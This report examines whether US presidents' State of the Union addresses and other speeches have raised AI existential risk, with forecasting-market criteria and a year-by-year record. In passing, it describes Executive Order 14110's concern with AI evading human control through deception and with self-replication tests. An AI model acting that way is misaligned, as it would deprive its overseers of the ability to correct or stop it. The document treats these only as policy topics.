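# AI Existential Risk and the State of the Union Address: How US Presidents and Politicians Have Treated AI Safety

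## What would count as a mention of AI existential risk?

The State of the Union address is the US president's annual speech to a joint session of Congress. AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers and executives who build AI systems regard that risk as real, and since at least 2024 forecasters have estimated the odds that a president will mention it in the address. Those odds are hard to interpret without defining a mention, because a president can discuss the dangers of AI at length without raising the possibility of extinction.

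### The address and how it comes about

Article II, Section 3 of the Constitution requires the president to give Congress information on the state of the union "from time to time" and to recommend "such measures as he shall judge necessary and expedient", but it does not require a speech. George Washington made the message annual, starting in 1790. According to the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Thomas Jefferson stopped delivering it in person, and presidents sent Congress a written report from 1801 to 1912. Woodrow Wilson resumed delivering it in person in 1913, Harry Truman's 1947 address was the first on television, and Lyndon Johnson moved the speech to prime time in 1965. Presidents still sometimes sent only a written message, as Jimmy Carter did with his last one in 1981.

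A president needs the cooperation of Congress to speak in the House chamber. The Speaker of the House sends an invitation, and both chambers pass a concurrent resolution that sets the time. This is nearly always a formality, but in January 2019, during a government shutdown, Speaker Nancy Pelosi withdrew her invitation to Donald Trump to speak on the 29th. He spoke on 5 February, after agreeing to reopen the government temporarily.

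No law governs how the speech is drafted. By custom, departments and agencies send the White House their proposals in the months before the speech, policy staff choose among them, and speechwriters turn the chosen proposals into a draft that the president and close advisers revise into the final days. Presidents made an average of 34 policy requests per address between 1965 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The President's State of the Union Address* (2016). Most subjects get only a sentence or two, and a single sentence is easy to add or cut shortly before the speech.

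The speech as delivered can also differ from the prepared text. Before Joe Biden's address of 7 March 2024, the White House released a prepared version, which appears in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Biden's 2024 State of the Union address* (2024). The official transcript, in the archive of the American Presidency Project, also includes Biden's exchanges with hecklers and slips that the White House corrected in brackets, changing "GTB" to "GDP" and "conflict" with China to "competition". A president could likewise add a mention of extinction while speaking, or skip one that was in the prepared text.

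The genre of the State of the Union address limits how a president is likely to mention AI existential risk. The communication scholars Karlyn Kohrs Campbell and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, whose work the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that presidents move from values to an assessment of a problem and then to a recommendation, and repeat this sequence many times in one speech. The tone is optimistic even in wartime, and no president has ever told Congress that a crisis was insurmountable. A president who raised AI extinction would very likely do so to announce a law or treaty, or to say that the country would not be frightened.

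Since Ronald Reagan in 1981, newly inaugurated presidents have addressed a joint session of Congress soon after taking office. These speeches look the same on television as the annual address, but the American Presidency Project marks them, including Trump's in March 2025, with an asterisk because they are not "technically" State of the Union addresses.

### Extinction, loss of control and the everyday sense of "AI safety"

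Extinction risk, the narrowest term in use, is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk is broader. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it by the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. Forecasters have had trouble with this definition. Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that a research team wanted to stay close to Ord and consulted experts, but still struggled to write satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or, especially, for the loss of long-term potential. Nobody can observe that a bad state of affairs is permanent, but judging whether a speech mentions existential risk is easier because a listener only has to recognise the idea.

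Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. Much of the worry about it concerns loss of control, in which such a system pursues goals people did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI act in line with human interests. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* describes a separate worry, that a nation, a group or even one person could use superintelligent AI to gain unfair control over everyone else. Loss of control and tyranny maintained by AI are existential risks only if people could never recover from them.

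Politicians who call AI dangerous usually mean harms other than human extinction. Researchers use "AI safety" to mean work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including extinction, while politicians tend to use it for child protection, fraud, fake images or national security. For example, Trump, then out of office, wrote that AI was "very dangerous for our Country" and called for strong laws in response to fake, AI-generated pictures circulating online that showed him aboard the plane of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump responds to fake photos of him on Epstein’s plane*.

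### The question on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. *Will a U.S. President’s State of the Union address mention the issue*, its question number 21284, is about whether a president's address will "mention the issue of AI existential risk" before 2025, 2030 or 2040. The listing contains only the title, dates and forecasts, with no definition of a mention. The verdicts below therefore rest on the title alone, and more detailed criteria could overturn some of them.

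The word "issue" in this question refers to a subject, whereas many other questions about presidential speech concern particular words. Another Metaculus question, *How many times will "artificial intelligence" be mentioned* (odelaney and PeterWildeford, 2024), asked forecasters to predict how often the phrase would be used in White House press briefings in 2024. The count was 19. The exchange Kalshi sells contracts that pay out if a named person uses a "particular word or phrase" in a given speech, whatever the person means by it. Biden's 2023 address shows how words alone can mislead. He called the climate crisis "an existential threat" (Eos, 2023), so a contract on the word "existential" would have paid out, though the sentence had nothing to do with AI. Conversely, a president who warned of machines that could end the human race would have raised the issue of AI existential risk without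 using any of the technical terms.

The only result so far is Metaculus's "no" for the 2025 deadline. Biden's 2024 address, which came before that deadline, had a line about AI and "peril". If the question was already open in March 2024, whoever settled it did not accept a general remark about danger as a mention of AI existential risk. If it opened later, the result doesn't show how such a remark would be judged, because Biden gave no further address that year.

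### Four kinds of mention

In an endorsing mention, the speaker treats AI existential risk as real or worth acting on, but need not think it likely. This distinction came up on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, in the market *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026*. Its creator ruled that presenting the danger as a possibility worth thinking about was enough, and that a politician who merely asked an expert about it at a hearing had not done so.

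Manifold's *Will an elected US Federal official express that "If anyone builds it"* set a tougher standard. The official had to sound as if their personal p(doom), researchers' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, was above 5%. The title comes from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI would lead to human extinction. "There are experts saying that if anyone builds it, everyone dies" did not meet the standard, and neither did a sentence about a "remote, hypothetical possibility" of humanity losing control of AI completely. Both would satisfy the Metaculus title, which sets no minimum level of belief.

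Reasonable people will disagree about whether a speech mentions AI existential risk if it names the risk only to reject it. On the wording, such a dismissal should count, because someone who calls a thing a hoax has mentioned it. The creator of the Manifold market on famous people decided that dismissals would not qualify, but that market was about who would "name AI as an existential threat", which nobody does by denying the threat, so the ruling does not carry over to a question about mentioning an issue. The argument against counting dismissals is that many people who follow the question presumably want to know whether the fear has gained official standing, and ridicule in the address would show only that the fear had become too prominent to ignore. Even if dismissals count, they have to identify the risk they dismiss. A strict judge could refuse "The AI doomers are wrong" because it refers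 to some people without stating their prediction.

Vague allusions are by far the most common of the four in political speech. The speaker refers to AI's dangers, or to the need for guardrails, without saying what might happen. Lines about keeping humans in control are harder to classify, because loss of control is one route to existential catastrophe, but the same words could also refer to weapons, hiring software or cars. Unless such a line gives some sign of scale or permanence, it is an allusion and should not count.

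The word "superintelligence" alone should not count either. It describes a capability, and a president might use it only to promise that America will get there first. It has also become weaker evidence since September 2026, when Trump floated "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a possible new name for AI. A president who adopted that name could use it repeatedly in a passage about data centres and jobs. A mention market on the word would then pay out, but the passage should not affect the Metaculus question.

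### Three real statements

Only Biden's statement comes from a State of the Union address to Congress. The other two are judged as if a US president had said the same words in one.

| Statement | Kind of mention | If naming the risk is enough | If the speaker must take it seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, March 2024 | Vague allusion | No | No |
| von der Leyen, September 2023 | Endorsing mention | Yes | Yes |
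| Trump, 21 September 2026 | Dismissive mention | Yes | No |

Biden's line came late in the speech, in a list of measures that he thought both parties could support. He asked Congress to "Harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril" and then to ban AI voice impersonations. Read literally, the first request describes AI as the protection and doesn't name the peril. The White House corrected other slips in the American Presidency Project transcript but left this sentence unchanged. The ban is the best clue to what he meant. In an interview on Connecticut Public (2024) the next day, the presenter Ari Shapiro connected it with a robocall that had imitated Biden's voice just before the New Hampshire primary, and his guest, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, responded by discussing disinformation in an election year. Biden's sentence doesn't qualify on either reading, because the literal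 one doesn't present AI as a danger and the Manifold creator had listed election tampering among the harms too small to count.

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, used the European Union's annual State of the Union speech to tell the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI. She then read out a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A judge who wanted a statement of her own belief might hesitate, because she was quoting others and gave no probability herself. But she adopted the warning, spoke of "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology, and proposed a global framework that included an expert body like the United Nations' climate panel. The Manifold market resolved "yes" for her speech, and one participant explained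 that she had discussed the possibility "without discarding it".

Trump's post on Truth Social, his social network, is the one case that depends on whether dismissing the risk counts as mentioning it. He wrote that the people who had once predicted death by global warming were now claiming "that AI is going to kill us, that robots are going to attack us", and called this more of a hoax than climate change. The conservative outlet Townhall carries the text in *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), and the left-leaning Raw Story covered it the same day in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The phrase "kill us", in a sentence that also includes "We'll all be dead", is clear enough to identify the risk. A week earlier he had been more explicit, describing the hoax as the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World",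 according to Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026).

Apart from the line about killing, nothing in Trump's post of 21 September would have counted under any rule. His promises that "We will be careful" and that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to" are vague allusions, and he also suggested "SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)" as a name for AI. A speech that used only those lines would have discussed AI without mentioning existential risk.

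### Whether a first-year joint address qualifies

A first-year joint address should not qualify under the Metaculus title, which specifies a "State of the Union address". Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump's State of the Union Address, 2026* makes the same distinction in a table that lists the speech of 24 February 2026 as a State of the Union address and the speech of 4 March 2025 simply as an "Address". The rules of Manifold's *Will there be a State of the Union in Q1 of 2026* also excluded in advance any speech titled "Address Before a Joint Session of Congress".

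Other sources use the term more loosely. The American Presidency Project considers it "probably harmless" for researchers to group first-year speeches with State of the Union addresses, since their effect on the public and on Congress should be the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Facts About the State of the Union Address*, which predates the 2026 speech, lets readers decide whether Trump's 2025 speech counts. If it doesn't, Bill Clinton held the record for the longest address. A Metaculus administrator who went by the spirit of the question could reasonably count a first-year speech.

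Whether a first-year joint address counts as a State of the Union matters most for the 2030 deadline. Trump has two State of the Union addresses left in his term, in 2027 and 2028. A new president will presumably give a first-year joint address in early 2029, but that president's first formal State of the Union would come in 2030, too late. That leaves three occasions if the joint address counts and two if it doesn't. Trump could also send a final written message in January 2029, as Carter did in 1981, but recent presidents have chosen not to, and it is doubtful that a written message would count as an "address".

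## What have State of the Union addresses said about AI?

No president has mentioned AI existential risk in a State of the Union address. Biden was the first to mention AI in one, in March 2024, and gave it two sentences. In his first-year joint address in March 2025, Trump mentioned an AI company and a faked image but never said "AI" on its own. His February 2026 State of the Union included about 200 words on AI, nearly all of them about electricity bills.

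### 2018 to 2022: no mention

Fei-Fei Li told Biden on the night of his 2024 State of the Union address that he had made history by mentioning AI in one for the first time. He answered, "yes, and we have to keep it safe", according to a radio interview she gave the next day, which also appears in WSHU's *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI* (2024). If she was right, AI was not mentioned in Trump's addresses of 2018, 2019 and 2020 or in Biden's first, in 2022. Her remark doesn't cover Biden's first-year joint address of April 2021, in which he listed the technologies in which the country had to lead as advanced batteries, biotechnology, computer chips and clean energy.

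The closest Trump came to mentioning AI in those years was in February 2019, when he asked Congress for investment in the "cutting edge industries of the future" without naming them. Within days, his science and technology office explained that they included AI, along with advanced manufacturing, quantum science and 5G mobile networks. Less than a week after the speech, he signed an order creating the American AI Initiative, which told federal agencies to prioritize AI research. Few viewers could have known that the phrase included AI, and he used it to ask for investment without mentioning any danger.

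### The passage cut in 2023

AI was nearly mentioned in the State of the Union a year before it first was. In *A short history of privacy in US State of the Union addresses*, J. Trevor Hughes, head of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, writes that AI "was lined up to make an appearance" in the speech of 7 February 2023, in a call for algorithmic transparency. This would have meant making companies disclose how their software ranks, recommends or decides things. Biden's stated aims were to curb discrimination and ease the country's divisions, but the final speech left the passage out. Gizmodo also noted that, according to early previews, Biden would press technology firms on how their algorithms work and influence politics, a subject he had raised in a newspaper article that January.

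The neighbouring material stayed in the speech. In *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, Biden (2023) accused social media companies of experimenting on children for profit. He asked for a bipartisan law to stop them collecting children's data and for a ban on advertising targeted at children. He also wanted to keep big online platforms from favouring their own products. Hughes gives no reason for the cut, and nobody seems to have published the missing words. They may not have included "AI", since Gizmodo describes the subject only as algorithms.

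If the passage had stayed in, the 2023 address might now count as the first to discuss AI, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The passage covered two harms, unfair treatment by software and the effect of social media feeds on politics, and did not mention extinction.

### 2024: promise, peril and faked voices

Expectations were higher the next year. Two days before the speech, Axios' *High hopes for AI and tech during the State of the Union* (2024) reported that AI policy specialists in Washington hoped Biden would discuss AI in detail, because his attention would help people who were drafting rules or seeking research money. Axios correctly warned that he was running for reelection and would mostly talk about the economy. Biden said only 16 words about AI, in a list of short requests he called his unity agenda, between children's online privacy and care for veterans.

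The White House's prepared text for Joe Biden's 2024 State of the Union address included the line "Harness the promise of A.I. and protect us from its peril." Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden's State of the Union Address, 2024* reproduces the text in full. The Associated Press supplied the same text to Fortune's *From Biden’s refusal to mention Trump by name to crowning America’s economy* (2024), labeled "as prepared for delivery". Biden said "to protect us from peril", according to the official transcript at govinfo (2024), the Government Publishing Office's archive. VentureBeat (2024) quoted the prepared wording as if he had spoken it.

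The prepared version is stronger because "its peril" makes AI the source of the danger, but it is still vague. The government's indexers apparently did not consider the passage important, since their list of subjects at the end of the official transcript includes marijuana and junk fees but not AI.

Biden did not say "artificial intelligence" either. The transcripts have only "AI," although *Robocalls are the least of our AI worries* (2024), an opinion article in The Hill, called his use of the full phrase a historic first. Trump did not say the full phrase in 2025 or 2026. If Li was right about the earlier years, no president has yet said it in a State of the Union address.

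Biden's second sentence on AI, "Ban AI voice impersonations and more", was the specific one. Investigators were by then looking into the robocall that had imitated him in New Hampshire. VentureBeat recounts that the state's attorney general had hired a firm to trace the calls, and that they were traced to a Texas company, Life Corporation, and a telephone carrier, Lingo Telecom. In early February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ordered Lingo to stop. Biden mentioned none of this and did not name a bill, although elsewhere in the speech he asked for several by name, including one from Senator Bob Casey against selling smaller packets at the same price.

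Senator Katie Britt of Alabama gave the Republican response from her kitchen, and led with the southern border.

### The joint address of March 2025

The letters "AI" appear only in the name "OpenAI" in the full transcript of Trump's 2025 speech, Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump's address to joint session of Congress (March 4, 2025)*. Trump credited his election for a $500 billion investment by OpenAI and Oracle but did not say what the money was for. It was for Stargate, a plan to build data centres for AI that he had announced at the White House in January.

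Trump raised the harm of deepfakes in a tribute to his wife. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that software, now usually AI, has made or altered to look real. Melania Trump's guests included Elliston Berry, a 15-year-old from Texas, whom the president introduced as the victim of "an illicit deepfake image produced by a peer". He said that, with Berry's help, the Senate had just passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. He looked forward to signing it, and joked that he would use it himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The passage, including his thanks to senators, was about 130 words long. The bill became law that May.

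In the Democratic response, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan said, "Migration, cyber threats, AI, environmental destruction, terrorism — one nation cannot face these issues alone," and added that Americans' safety depended on having allies. Of all the remarks in these speeches and responses, hers comes closest to treating AI as a danger to whole countries. But it is also vague, because she was arguing for alliances and didn't say what AI might do.

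### February 2026: electricity bills

Trump's address of 24 February 2026 was the longest ever, at about 108 minutes. Around 200 of its 10,600 words, or roughly 2 per cent, were about AI, according to Axios' *Trump goes quiet on AI in State of the Union address*.

Almost all of that was one passage on electricity. Trump said many Americans were worried that "energy demand from AI data centers" could unfairly raise their bills, and announced that he had negotiated a "ratepayer protection pledge" (ratepayers are electricity customers). Under the pledge, big technology companies would have to supply their own power, by building plants next to their data centres if necessary. He said that because the new demand would not fall on the old grid, nobody's prices would go up, and in many places they would go down.

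Trump had reason to bring up data centres. *What Trump Did and Didn't Say About AI* (Kliger, 2026), an analysis in Tech Policy Press, describes a backlash against them that had already become an election issue. More than 230 groups had asked Congress in December for a national halt to new data centres. In Georgia, Democrats had won two seats on the state's utility regulator after campaigning for limits on data centre growth.

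Trump did not name the companies or explain how anyone would enforce the pledge, though the White House planned to bring the companies in the following week to formalise it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, called it "a handshake agreement with Big Tech". Kliger notes that several of the companies had already promised much the same. Google, for example, said it was paying its data centres' energy costs in full. The more serious objection was that the pledge dealt with the wrong cost. Brandon Owens, a grid specialist, argued that most of the pressure on prices was coming from power lines and preparing the system for new demand, and that those costs remain even when a data centre generates its own electricity. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School thought the pledge was aimed at the wrong people, since utilities and grid operators do more than data-centre developers to affect what customers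 pay.

The other AI references came much later, again in praise of the first lady. Trump credited her with "championing A.I. legislation", which Kliger takes to mean the Take It Down Act, and shortly afterwards mentioned the Presidential AI Challenge. GovCIO Media's *Trump Touts AI Energy Pledge, Drug Pricing Site* (2026) explains that she launched this competition the previous August for schoolchildren and their teachers, who must study, build or use an AI tool to address a community problem.

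Published counts differ because sources grouped the mentions differently. Axios counted two AI comments, treating the tribute to the first lady as one and describing it as a reference to an education initiative. Kliger counted three because he listed the legislation and the competition separately. The Ballotpedia transcript contains "AI" three times, in two passages, which is consistent with both counts.

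Reporters who covered technology found the omissions more striking. GovCIO Media listed AI safety, ethics and regulation among the missing subjects. Jones (2026), in *Trump’s State of the Union address largely skips AI*, had expected him to discuss the technological race with China, the government's own use of AI, and the fear of losing jobs to it. An AI company used its software to predict the speech and got nearly every major talking point right, but it was also wrong about AI. Near the end, Trump did say that Americans were "pioneering the next great American breakthroughs that will change the entire world", but he did not name the breakthroughs, just as he had not named the industries of the future in 2019.

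Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia gave the Democratic response and did not mention AI, though by Kliger's account she had won office partly by promising tougher rules for data centres. Representative Summer Lee, who answered for the small, left-wing Working Families Party, spoke of "AI moguls that see no place for you or me in their future". She was complaining about wealth, and went straight on to compare the moguls' growing portfolios with unemployment among Black women. Out of context, the line could be mistaken for a warning about humanity being replaced.

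### The record since 2018

The table leaves out responses that did not mention AI.

| Year | Speaker | Words used | Risk named | Existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | None | None | No |
| 2019 | Trump | None; "industries of the future" | None | No |
| 2020 | Trump | None | None | No |
| 2021 | Biden (joint address) | None | None | No |
| 2022 | Biden | None | None | No |
| 2023 | Biden | None; planned passage on algorithms cut | None | No |
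| 2024 | Biden | "promise of AI"; "AI voice impersonations" | Unspecified "peril"; faked voices | No |
| 2025 | Trump (joint address) | "OpenAI"; "deepfake" | Faked intimate images | No |
| 2025 | Slotkin (Democratic response) | "AI", in a list of threats | Unspecified | No |
| 2026 | Trump | "AI data centers"; "A.I. legislation"; "presidential A.I. challenge" | Higher electricity bills | No |
| 2026 | Lee (Working Families response) | "AI moguls" | Inequality and exclusion | No |

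### Why these harms and not others?

Presidents have raised three specific AI harms in their State of the Union addresses: faked voices, faked intimate images and higher electricity prices. They may pick harms that already have a victim and a bill waiting in Congress. Trump's 2026 speech followed that pattern on other subjects. For example, he introduced Dalilah Coleman, a small girl badly hurt in a road accident, and then asked for a "Dalilah law" to stop states giving commercial driving licences to people in the country illegally.

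Of the three AI harms, only the faked images fully fit the explanation. Berry was in the gallery, and the Take It Down Act had passed one chamber of Congress. The faked voices fit partly. Biden himself was a victim, but he asked for a ban without pointing to a bill. Electricity hardly fits. Trump presented no one whose electricity bill had gone up, and spoke of what data centres "could" do to prices. He asked Congress for nothing, because the pledge was a deal with companies.

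The explanation also predicts mentions of AI harms that were not in the speech. By February 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to keep companies from offering chatbot "companions" to minors. Other members had introduced bills to retrain workers displaced by AI. Trump mentioned neither subject, so a pending bill and sympathetic victims are evidently not enough to get an AI harm into the speech.

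Under a looser version, the president needs a harm that people already recognise and some action he can request or announce. This version fits better because it covers all three cases and an older one. Hughes recalls that Richard Nixon used his 1974 address to warn that data banks and "electronic snooping" were eroding privacy. Nixon named no victim, and he offered "a major initiative" to define and protect the right to privacy. But the looser version explains less, because most political problems meet its conditions. Job losses and children's use of chatbots met them in 2026, and that year's address still did not mention either.

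Personal interest may explain some of the presidents' choices of which harms to mention. The faked voice in New Hampshire was Biden's, and the campaign against faked images was Melania Trump's. Electricity prices, however, worried Trump's party more than his household, and two presidents and three harms are too few to separate personal interest from the other explanations.

Extinction would be an awkward subject for the address on any of these accounts. Nobody in the gallery can have suffered it, and Axios complained that even the electricity passage in 2026 was confined to "a present-day concern". A president who wanted to raise extinction would have to rely entirely on having something to announce. Trump's pledge shows that an announcement can be enough to get a subject into the speech, at least when voters expect the danger to affect their next electricity bill.

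## What have presidents said about the danger in other settings?

Kamala Harris, as vice president, said in London in November 2023 that some threats from AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". No sitting president appears to have made such a strong statement before 10 September 2026. Obama answered the idea with a joke in 2016, Biden came close to saying it several times, and Trump called AI dangerous in reference to fake videos. Most of their remarks on the danger were vague, and some of their speeches about AI did not mention its dangers.

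### Obama and the power cord

Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of Wired and, according to MIT News, chose MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito to talk with him about AI. The magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, asked about the worries of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, reprinted the exchange.

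Obama first discussed concerns he considered more immediate. He said a program that could learn to play Go might soon learn to beat the stock market, and a self-teaching program told to get hold of the nuclear codes would be a serious problem. He said he had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". They should worry about hostile states and groups breaking into computer systems. When Ito said that general AI would need a dozen or two more breakthroughs, which people could watch for, Obama replied that someone just had to stay close to the power cord and pull it at the right moment.

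This was a mildly dismissive mention. Obama named the risk clearly but deferred it with the word "yet". His joke assumes that people would notice the danger in time and that the machine would not have prepared for them to pull the plug. Researchers worried about loss of control reject both assumptions. Trump gave much the same answer in September 2026, when he said "We'll have a little gear", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). By then Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI, as Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reported.

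### Biden's alarm in 2023

On 4 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, Biden dropped in on a White House meeting between Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told them, according to Fortune (2023). The official White House account (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

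Four weeks later he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that he had met leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some of them were very worried AI could overtake human thinking and planning. This is probably the closest Biden came in public to expressing the fear of losing control of AI. But he attributed the worry to the scientists and did not say what would happen if they were right.

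His later remarks that summer were more conventional. In San Francisco on 20 June he spoke of managing risks to society, the economy and national security. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) reports that he gave disinformation and job losses as examples. A month later, when AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, he warned of possible threats to "our democracy and our values" (Biden, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

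In private Biden seems to have been more worried than these remarks suggest. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Reed was promoting a new policy at the time, and watching a thriller is weak evidence of what a president believes. Biden had evidently come across the idea of an AI that turns on people, but the measures the reporters trace to his personal concern dealt with labelling fakes and protecting older people from telephone fraud.

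Biden was similarly cautious in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023). He told the assembly on 19 September that AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril", and that governments had to make sure "we govern this technology, not the other way around". The second remark is a vague allusion to loss of control. Taken literally, it describes technology governing people, but Biden had just contrasted "tools of opportunity" with "weapons of oppression", and he said nothing about machines acting on their own. He used the phrase "existential threat" in the speech to describe climate change, which he said threatened all of humanity.

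### What Biden's order covered and what he said about it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make demands of private companies for national defence.

The official text, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), begins by listing fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The more drastic dangers come in the definitions. The order applied its strictest rules to "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general AI models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden's drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

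- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

In the last case, Obama's power cord might not help. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre, commenting for the national security think tank CNAS (2023), explained that users can often remove such safeguards with a few hundred dollars of extra training.

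Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the finished models and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, these had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The rule applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. It gave officials information about a possible loss of control, but no power to stop a release.

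Biden described the order differently at the signing. In the transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he says he will make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems are safe "before allowing them to be used". That promises much more than the reporting rule delivered. He also didn't mention AI evading human control or copying itself, although the order told companies to report whether their systems could self-replicate. He talked about hackers, about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, about social media and teenagers, and at some length about faked voices that could fool people's families, joking about hearing his own ("When the hell did I say that?").

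### Harris in London

Harris spoke at the US embassy in London two days later, the day before she was due to take part in British prime minister Rishi Sunak's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they are "profound" and "demand global action."

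Her statement is an endorsing mention on any reasonable reading, because she used the phrase in its proper sense, accepted the threats as real and called for action. But both of her examples involved people using AI as a weapon. She didn't mention that an AI system might itself escape control, a possibility included in the order Biden had signed that Monday.

She then spent longer broadening the meaning of "existential". She said some threats already causing harm "also feel existential" to many people. She described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said the definition of AI safety had to include "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

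Harris may have wanted to add present harms to an agenda that other governments were building around catastrophe, while keeping catastrophe on it, or she may have mentioned extinction mainly to change the subject. Her announcements slightly favour the first reading, since they included both a US AI Safety Institute to write testing standards for AI models and a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. Boak and O'Brien give a political reason for the emphasis on present harms. Labour and civil rights groups, important Democratic allies, had been pressing the White House to deal with them.

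Harris does not seem to have made the point central to her campaign. When she accepted the Democratic nomination in August 2024, she promised that America would lead the world on space and AI and beat China in the competition for the 21st century. She was now speaking to voters rather than AI specialists, and she did not mention the dangers of AI.

### Biden's last year

In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, his final speech to the UN, given on 24 September 2024, Biden (2024) named "profound risks, from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons". He admitted, more frankly than most politicians, that nobody knew how AI would evolve, and said there might be no greater test of leadership than how governments dealt with it. He also feared that AI would give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. But he did not suggest that such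 a tyranny would be permanent, and a new pathogen is not in itself an extinction threat. The speech gave AI more prominence than his State of the Union had in March, but it was still vague about the worst case.

The following month he issued a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it he also directed the AI Safety Institute to test leading models, including for the ability to take harmful actions on their own. Again, his written instructions dealt with dangers that he did not address in his speeches.

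On 13 January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Biden ended a foreign policy speech by urging his successor to continue work on AI and climate, a choice that Michigan Public's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) called "somewhat surprising". Two days later, in *Joe Biden's Farewell Address* (transcript published by Rev), he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time, with profound possibilities and risks for the economy, security, society and humanity. He said that without safeguards it could threaten rights, privacy, work and the nation's defence, and that America, not China, had to lead its development.

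"Humanity" suggests a scale that "peril" in Biden's State of the Union did not, but the threats he went on to list were ordinary ones, so this too is a vague allusion. Tech Policy Press' *Rein In Tech, But Beat China* compared his warning about a "tech-industrial complex" with Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military one, and said he then became "a nervous cheerleader" for the companies developing AI. Government archivists put AI first in the subject list for Biden's *Farewell Address to the Nation* (2025), after leaving it off the list for his 2024 State of the Union.

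### Trump and Vance, 2024 to 2025

Trump sounded more alarmed about AI as a candidate than he later did as president. In February 2024 he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that it was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, because there was no real solution to it. His example was a video of a fake Trump endorsing a product, which he could hardly tell from the real thing. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming, but also that America had to be at the front of it. The February remark should be classified as a vague allusion because the danger he described was impersonation, although "most dangerous" on its own sounds like existential risk.

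JD Vance, Trump's vice president, set the tone of the new administration at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He rejected safety as a priority but did not mention existential risk or say which danger he meant, so a listener could have taken him to mean censorship, European regulation or extinction.

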